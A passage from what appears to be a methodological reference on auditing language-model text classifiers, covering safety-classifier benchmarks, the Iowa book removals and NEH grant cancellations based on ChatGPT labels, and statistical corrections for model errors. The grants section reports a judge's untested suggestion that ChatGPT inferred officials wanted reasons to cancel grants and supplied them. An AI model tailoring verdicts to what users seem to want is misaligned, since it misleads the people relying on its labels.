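| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |

The training raised the larger model's score by about 14 points on the internal test but by less than three on either public dataset. Part of that difference comes from the scoring. If there were five policies and errors were independent, raising accuracy on each policy from 80% to 86% would raise the share of answers correct on all five from 33% to 47%. The internal policies may also resemble those used in training.

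OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. It also warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning can misstate the policy, so a reviewer has to check that reasoning against the policy text.

Newer models of this kind include *SingGuard* (2026), which judges conversations and images against whatever rules the operator has activated. *Shieldstral* (2026), from the French company Mistral, answers one yes-or-no question about each text, such as whether it promotes violence. Its training pairs the same text with one question whose answer is yes and another whose answer is no, so the model can't succeed by detecting harmful content in general.

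Shieldstral's training method resembles CoPE's, but Shieldstral learns to tell one category from another, such as violence from kidnapping, while CoPE learns from several definitions of the same category. Shieldstral's makers also removed training examples whose labels differed from those a language model gave. This probably removed many errors, but it may also have removed texts labelled under unusual definitions, which a model needs to learn to follow such definitions.

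The model's makers report an F1 of 91.3% on their own test of adaptability, which used texts that a language model wrote to fit a particular category. Majumdar and colleagues then tested the model and Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained on a fixed set of categories, on Bluesky's policy. They compared each with the general-purpose model it was built from. Their results on random posts differed greatly from the makers' figure.

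| Model | Policy in the prompt | Posts flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shieldstral | Bluesky's | 34% | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| Mistral's general model | Bluesky's | 10% | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Its own | 12% | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Bluesky's | 7% | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Llama 4 | Bluesky's | 7% | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 |

Much of the gap between 91% and 13% comes from the low base rate of violations. If half the posts had been violations, the same error rates would have given Shieldstral an F1 of about 0.84. But the base rate can't explain why Shieldstral did worse than the general model on the same posts. Its training on short questions may have prepared it poorly for a 3,000-word policy. Special training made both models worse at this task. Majumdar and colleagues did not test CoPE or gpt-oss-safeguard, so it is unknown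 whether either would do better.

### The cost of clarity

Drafters can usually make a rule clearer by narrowing it, but the narrower rule may not do what they wanted. The word list from the start of this reference is a perfectly clear rule, but it misclassifies all three of the original toy posts.

One of the automatic rewrites by He and colleagues began with the rule about long-term risks to humanity. The method kept choosing versions on which the simulated readers agreed, and it ended with a rule requiring every response to include "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Readers can easily agree on whether a response contains a song, but the rule no longer has anything to do with its original purpose. The human checkers did not accept this version as keeping the rule's meaning, and they rejected three of the method's other four rewrites. He and colleagues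 acknowledge that consistent verdicts may not match what the rulemaker intended.

A clearer rule can cover the wrong messages, and this is harder to notice when the results are less absurd. Suppose a platform's harassment rule covers messages "intended to frighten", and coders keep disagreeing about intent. If the platform replaced the phrase with a list of violent expressions, coders would agree more often. But the new rule would cover friends who trade mock threats and miss a stranger who tries to frighten a singer by politely asking whether she was in a white Jeep, which implies that he has been watching her.

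Chakrabarti and colleagues argue that insisting on clear policies may be valuable in itself, because it forces a platform to state its criteria instead of relying on shared judgement. Their argument is persuasive for rules that thousands of reviewers must apply consistently, since users can then predict what the platform will remove. It is less persuasive for rules that drafters deliberately leave open, such as those that depend on what is "reasonable".

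Before rewriting a rule, drafters can collect cases that it should and should not cover, and have people who know its purpose label them. If a revision raises agreement but leads to wrong answers on these cases, it has changed what the rule covers rather than clarified it. If no wording avoids this problem, the drafters can keep the rule's open-ended clause, let the model handle the clear cases, and send those that depend on the clause to a person.

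## What should an audit show before anyone relies on the labels?

Anyone who uses a model to sort real texts needs to know how often it mislabels them. An audit measures this by having experts check a sample. Officials in two American cases, one about library books and one about research grants, acted on ChatGPT's answers without an audit.

### Library books in Iowa

In May 2023, Iowa's governor signed a law that bars school libraries from holding material with "descriptions or visual depictions of a sex act". Pendharkar (2023), in *An Iowa District Used AI to Figure Out Which Books to Ban*, reports that the Mason City school district asked ChatGPT whether nearly 50 commonly banned books contained such descriptions or depictions. ChatGPT answered yes for 19, including *Beloved* and *The Kite Runner*, and the district removed them all.

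According to Popular Science's *School district uses ChatGPT to help remove library books* (2023), the district asked ChatGPT whether each book contained "a description or depiction of a sex act". An administrator said this was the specific language of the law. But the law also defines "sex act". The definition, which the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Iowa quotes in its *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), lists six kinds of sexual contact. ChatGPT received the term without its definition and, as far as the reports show, the name of each book without its text, so it could only answer from what it had learned about the book in training.

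Journalists who asked ChatGPT about the 19 books got different answers. Popular Science asked which ones contained "explicit or sexual scenes", and ChatGPT listed only four. It first described *The Kite Runner* as having little to no explicit sexual content, then said in a follow-up that the novel describes a sexual assault. When Education Week ran the titles through ChatGPT, some answers included advice to consult educators or parents before deciding.

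Popular Science worded its question differently from the district's. A book can describe a sex act without being explicit, so a "no" to Popular Science's question doesn't contradict a "yes" to the district's. The journalists showed that the result depended heavily on the question, but they did not measure how many of the 19 answers were wrong, which would have required someone to check the books.

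The district did make some checks. The administrator knew some of the books from teaching English, a librarian found nothing surprising on the list, and the superintendent looked up the 19 titles on a website where parents review books. But the reported checks of the final list covered only the books ChatGPT had flagged, so they would not have revealed any it had missed. The district had also started with books already challenged over sexual content, so almost any selection from them would have looked plausible.

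The administrator called the test for sex acts "more objective" than the law's requirement that books be age-appropriate. Other districts found the test hard to apply even with the books in hand. Officials in Iowa City spent what one of them called "an inordinate amount of time" on Walt Whitman's *Leaves of Grass* and were still unsure they had decided correctly. In August 2024, a state rule added that merely mentioning a sex act does not count, so some answers that looked right in 2023 could be wrong under the later wording. In March 2025, the court blocked enforcement of the removal requirement on constitutional grounds unrelated to ChatGPT's accuracy.

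### Humanities grants

The second case involved more than $100 million. In April 2025, officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body set up to cut spending, cancelled over 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) grants. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), the judge’s ruling in the resulting lawsuit, describes how the officials chose which grants to cancel.

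NEH staff had already rated grants for their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and related subjects. Justin Fox, a DOGE official, gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant that staff had rated "N/A" and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer yes or no, with an explanation, in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and testified that he did not know how ChatGPT understood it.

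Fox's question was also broader than the order it was supposed to carry out. The president had told agencies to identify grantees funded "to provide or advance" DEI programmes. A history of discrimination relates to DEI in some sense, but funding it does not necessarily provide or advance a DEI programme. Even a model that answered the question perfectly would therefore have flagged grants outside the order.

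ChatGPT flagged as DEI a study of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes and a project to digitise old anatomical books with movable flaps. In *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's HVAC*, Rogelberg (2026) found 11 grants for heating and ventilation equipment in the released spreadsheet. ChatGPT had flagged two of them, one of which would supposedly help a museum reach "diverse audiences". It's hard to think of a definition of DEI that covers museum ventilation, but the 11 descriptions differed, so this is not a clean test of consistency.

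McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred that the officials wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them. That is plausible but untested. Someone could test it by asking ChatGPT for reasons to keep each grant, or by asking a neutral question that includes a definition.

### How many grants did ChatGPT flag?

News reports have confused the number of grants ChatGPT flagged with the number that officials marked as DEI. Rogelberg writes that ChatGPT flagged 1,057 of 1,163 grants, which would be 91%. But according to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026), the 1,057 also includes grants that NEH staff flagged. The spreadsheet's column of reasons supports this, because each entry contains either ChatGPT's explanation or a note that the NEH had identified the DEI involvement.

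| Group of grants | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Rated "N/A" by staff and put to ChatGPT | 1,162 |
| Marked as DEI by staff or ChatGPT | 1,057 |
| Marked by neither, but reviewed anyway | about 400 |
| On DOGE's cancellation lists | about 1,477 |
| Spared | about 40 |

As a rough estimate from these figures, ChatGPT flagged about 760 of the 1,162 grants it processed, or two-thirds. This assumes that the 400 or so unmarked grants all came from those 1,162. A precise figure would require counting the rows in the spreadsheet, which is among the exhibits published by ACLS (2026), the council that brought the suit.

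About 97% of the grants were cancelled, far more than ChatGPT can have marked as DEI. Officials presumed that an unmarked grant was wasteful and cancelled it unless it fitted the administration's priorities. Since they did not let anyone exempt a grant marked as DEI, the 40 or so that survived presumably came from the 400 unmarked ones. An unmarked grant therefore had only about a one-in-ten chance of surviving. An accurate classifier would have changed the stated reasons for many cancellations but, under the same policy, probably not many of the outcomes.

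McMahon held that the cancellations discriminated by viewpoint, in violation of the First Amendment, that they violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no statutory authority to cancel the grants. These holdings do not depend on ChatGPT's error rate, because the defects would have remained even with perfect labels and bad labels alone would not have created them. The government argued that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (Collins, 2026) reports that McMahon rejected this argument and called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument".

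The government appealed on July 6, 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, which still listed the case as ongoing in late August. The scholarly groups had already appealed separately over the closure of NEH offices.

### What to fix before checking any labels

Before anyone draws a sample, the operator should record the rule with its definitions, exceptions and date, the complete prompt, the exact model version and its settings, and the material the model will see. The record should also give the cut-off for a flag and explain how the operator will handle refusals and malformed answers. Reports on the Iowa case name only "ChatGPT", and OpenAI has replaced the underlying model several times since, so nobody can now repeat the district's test exactly.

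Auditors should also alter the rule at this stage and check whether the model's verdicts change to match, since results under one version of a policy are weak evidence of how the model will handle the next.

Before seeing the results, the operator should then state what result would be good enough and for what use, because choosing the standard afterwards makes it too easy to pass. Suppose a platform will let the model remove posts automatically only if at least 80% of its flags are right. If auditors check 200 flagged posts, they would need to find about 172 right, or 86%, to be reasonably confident that the true figure is above 80%.

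### A model with 90% recall and 37% precision

Suppose a model labels 10,000 texts, of which 5% truly fall under the rule. Its recall is 90%, and its specificity, the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged, is 92%.

| | True cases | Other texts | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 450 | 760 | 1,210 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 8,740 | 8,790 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The model labels about 92% of the texts correctly, but only 450 of its 1,210 flags are right, a precision of 37%. It flags 90% of true cases and 8% of non-cases, but there are 19 times as many non-cases, so most of its flags are wrong. If true cases fell to 1% of texts and the model still flagged each group at the same rate, precision would drop to 10%.

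At the start, the auditors know only that the model flagged 1,210 texts. Suppose they draw 200 of these at random, and experts find that 74 are true cases. Their estimate of precision is 37%, with a standard error of √(0.37 × 0.63 / 200), or 3.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 44%, so the 1,210 flags probably include between 370 and 530 true cases.

Checking flagged texts cannot show what the model missed, so the auditors also need a random sample of the unflagged ones. The number of missed cases is harder to estimate because only 50 of the 8,790 unflagged texts are true cases. A sample of 200 has about a one-in-three chance of containing none. If the experts find one true case in the sample, the best estimate is 44 missed cases, but the interval runs from 1 to about 240. Even if the auditors knew that the model had found exactly 450 true cases, its recall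 could be between 65% and nearly 100%.

Experts would have to check around 2,000 unflagged texts to estimate the number of missed cases to within about 25. If the model gives each text a score, auditors can check fewer texts by sampling more heavily from the unflagged ones with high scores, where most missed cases are likely to be. They then have to record each text's chance of selection and give proportionally less weight to texts they oversampled.

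### Blind labelling and errors by group

The experts should not know what the model decided, because they might adopt its labels, as the crowdworkers in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment did. Auditors should remove the labels and also mix the two samples in random order, because an expert who knows that a model flagged every text in a file will look for violations. At least two experts should label each text independently, with the safeguards that any gold standard needs.

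An overall error rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 10,000 texts are split evenly between two groups, and 5% of the texts in each group are true cases. Recall is 90% in both groups, but specificity is 96% in group A and 88% in group B, so overall specificity is 92%.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True cases | 5% | 5% |
| Texts flagged | 8.3% | 15.9% |
| Precision | 54% | 28% |

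Members of group B face three times as many false flags. A researcher who compared the raw flags would also conclude that group B breaks the rule almost twice as often, although the true rates are equal. This could happen if one group uses violent slang more often and the model reacts to the words.

Auditors who want results by group have to plan for them. If 200 flagged texts are split equally among ten groups, each group has only 20, and a precision of 37% has a margin of error of 21 points. That margin is too wide to compare the groups, so the auditors should either check more texts or choose in advance the few comparisons that matter.

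Experts should also record why each error happened. Suppose 90 of the 126 false alarms in the sample are posts that quote a threat to report it, like the police post. The operator then knows that the model handles the exclusion badly and can change the prompt or send such posts to a person. Among the misses, experts should separately count posts that convey a threat without violent words, like the back-door post. In the grants case, a breakdown of errors by type would soon have shown that ChatGPT was flagging equipment and digitisation projects because their descriptions mentioned access.

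### What to do after an update

A new model version needs a new audit, but experts don't have to label every text again. The operator can run both versions on the same texts. If 300 of 10,000 verdicts change, experts need to label only those 300 to find out whether accuracy rose or fell, since the other verdicts are equally right or wrong under both versions. The audit should report corrections and new errors separately. If an update corrects 160 verdicts and spoils 140, reporting only the net gain of 20 would hide the new errors, which may all concern one group or one exception.

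The texts being labeled change too. New slang can make a model miss more cases, and a drop in the number of true cases lowers precision even if the model stays the same. Operators should therefore check a fresh random sample at regular intervals and hold part of it back from whoever edits the prompt.

### Correcting a count

A researcher may only want to know how common the cases are. The raw answer in the worked example is 12.1%, more than double the true share. Epidemiologists correct test results for known error rates with a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978, and it works equally well for a model's flags:

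true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.121 + 0.92 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.92 − 1) = 0.041 / 0.82 = 5%.

The correction is exact here because the example supplies the exact error rates. In practice, researchers often take these rates from a benchmark, and when cases are rare, small differences between the rates on the benchmark and on their own texts can change the estimate a lot. Suppose specificity is 92% on the benchmark but 94% on the researcher's texts. The model would flag 10.2% of the texts, and the formula would return 2.7% instead of 5%. If specificity on those texts were 90%, the formula would return 7.3%.

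An audit of the researcher's own texts avoids borrowed error rates. The researcher multiplies the flagged share by its precision and adds the share of unflagged texts multiplied by the rate of missed cases among them:

true share = 0.121 × 0.37 + 0.879 × 0.005 = 4.9%

Checking 200 texts from each pile gives a margin of error of roughly 1.2 points either way. A much worse model would have widened that margin, but the estimate would have been just as sound.

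### Correcting a research finding

Most studies go beyond counting and use the model's labels in a regression, for example to test whether threats rose after an election or whether one party makes more promises than another. The two groups in the earlier example show why the results can be wrong even when overall accuracy is high. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) found that using model labels directly led to substantial bias and misleading confidence intervals, even when 80% to 90% of the labels were correct.

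Their remedy, design-based supervised learning (DSL), combines the model's labels for all the texts with expert labels for a random sample. In its simplest form, it replaces the label of each text with a corrected value:

corrected value = M + (R / π) × (Y − M)

M is the model's label and Y is the expert's, each 1 for a case and 0 otherwise. R is 1 if an expert checked the text and 0 if not, and π is the text's chance of being checked. Unchecked texts keep the model's label. For a checked text, the method multiplies the expert's correction by the number of texts it represents.

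In the worked example, each flagged text had a 200 in 1,210 chance of being checked, so each checked one stands for about 6 flagged texts. A wrong flag gets a value of 1 − 6.05 = −5.05. The one missed case the experts found stands for 44 unflagged texts and gets a value of 44. Although these values are far outside the range of 0 to 1, the average over all 10,000 texts is 4.9%, the same as before. The researcher can then use the values in a regression in place of the labels. The full method first combines the model's label with other information about the text to make a better prediction, and it fits and applies the prediction on separate parts of the data.

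DSL makes no assumption about how accurate the model is, but it does assume that the researcher knows every text's chance of being checked and that this chance is never zero. A study that checked only the flagged texts, as the Iowa district did, would break this assumption and could not correct for missed cases. The method also treats the expert labels as correct, so if the experts misread the rule, the corrected result will contain the same mistake. Its confidence intervals are reliable only with enough expert labels, and a sample with a single missed case is too small.

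Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, rests on the same idea. For a simple share, the estimate is:

estimate = average of M over all texts − average of (M − Y) over the checked texts

The model's average in the example is 12.1%. In a random sample of 400 texts, the model would on average flag 30.4 non-cases and miss two cases, making its average 7.1 percentage points too high. Subtracting this gives 5%. The basic version of this correction assumes that the checked texts are a random sample from the same population as the others. It would fail if, say, experts checked posts from 2024 and the researcher applied the correction to posts from 2026.

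Correcting the bias does not guarantee a more precise estimate. The table shows the margin of error each method would give in the worked example with 400 expert labels.

| Method | Expected 95% margin around 5% |
| --- | --- |
| Expert labels only, 400 random texts | ±2.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, same texts | ±2.7 points |
| The same, with less weight on the model's labels | ±1.8 points |
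| DSL, 200 flagged and 200 unflagged texts | ±1.2 points |

Basic prediction-powered inference gives a wider margin of error than using the experts' labels alone, because the model mislabels 8.1% of texts and only 5% are true cases. A later version, *PPI++* (2023), solves this by choosing how much weight to give the model's labels. The smallest margin comes from choosing which texts the experts label. Half of their labels go to the flagged texts, which are 12% of the collection but contain most of the true cases.

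### LLM hacking

A researcher who skips these corrections can also get different findings by changing the model or the prompt. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) call this "LLM hacking" in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They used 18 models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social-science studies, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the resulting 13 million labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one the human labels supported.

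The best models led to wrong conclusions for about a third of the hypotheses, and small models for about half. The errors included false discoveries, missed effects, and effects with the wrong direction or size. Models that labelled more accurately led to fewer wrong conclusions, but even very accurate ones still led to some, particularly when a result was close to the threshold for statistical significance. Someone who wanted a particular result could nearly always get it by trying a few models and rewording the prompt a handful of times.

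These rates do not measure the share of published findings that are wrong. They depend on which hypotheses the team chose to test, and the team treated the human labels as correct, although some are surely wrong. The models are also more than a year old, and better ones should make fewer errors. The underlying problem will shrink more slowly, because a small bias that differs between groups can still produce a false finding when a study has many thousands of texts.

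Human labels gave the best protection against false discoveries. Common statistical corrections did little to reduce the overall risk of a wrong conclusion, because they largely traded false discoveries for missed effects. Researchers can make manipulation harder by choosing the model and prompt before they see the results and by reporting every configuration they tried. These steps matter even with a correction, because a researcher who runs 20 corrected analyses and publishes only the most striking one will still mislead readers.

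### Decisions about one person

None of these corrections can identify which individual labels are wrong. The corrected share in the worked example is 5%, as it should be, but 760 of the flagged texts still don't break the rule. The corrected share is good enough for a study of how common threats are, but it doesn't help someone who wrote one of those 760 texts, and a moderator can't use a corrected value of −5.05 to decide whether to remove a post.

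Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is the most relevant audit figure for a decision about one person, and it should be measured on cases like theirs. The precision needed depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If wrongly acting is k times as harmful as wrongly failing to act, acting does less expected harm only when the chance that the flag is right exceeds k / (k + 1). For example, someone who thinks canceling a deserving grant is four times as bad as keeping an undeserving one should require more than 80%. A model with 37% precision falls far short, though its highest-scoring flags might reach that level, and an audit could check them separately.

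Even at 80% precision, one in five flagged people is wrongly flagged, and the average doesn't show which ones. In a fair process, someone should therefore also read the full material in each case under the actual rule, tell the person affected which part of the rule applies, and give them a way to appeal. In the grants case, the officials never read the applications, and their notices did not mention DEI or identify what was wrong with any particular project.

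A model with low precision can still be useful for choosing which texts people review. Reviewers who read only the 1,210 flagged texts would have 88% less to read and still see 450 of the 500 true cases. Missing the other 50 may be acceptable if the task is to find rude posts, but not if it is to find credible threats to kill someone.

This works only if the reviewers have enough time and the power to overrule the model. The NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, wrote to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a grant when the stated reason showed no DEI component. He did not know that ChatGPT had written the reasons, and the DOGE officials rejected his recommendation.

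The Iowa district had a much smaller task and didn't need statistics to check nearly 50 books. Staff could have asked the model for the passage behind each "yes", found it in the book and compared it with the six kinds of contact in the statute. A "no" would have taken longer to check, because someone would have had to read the whole book.
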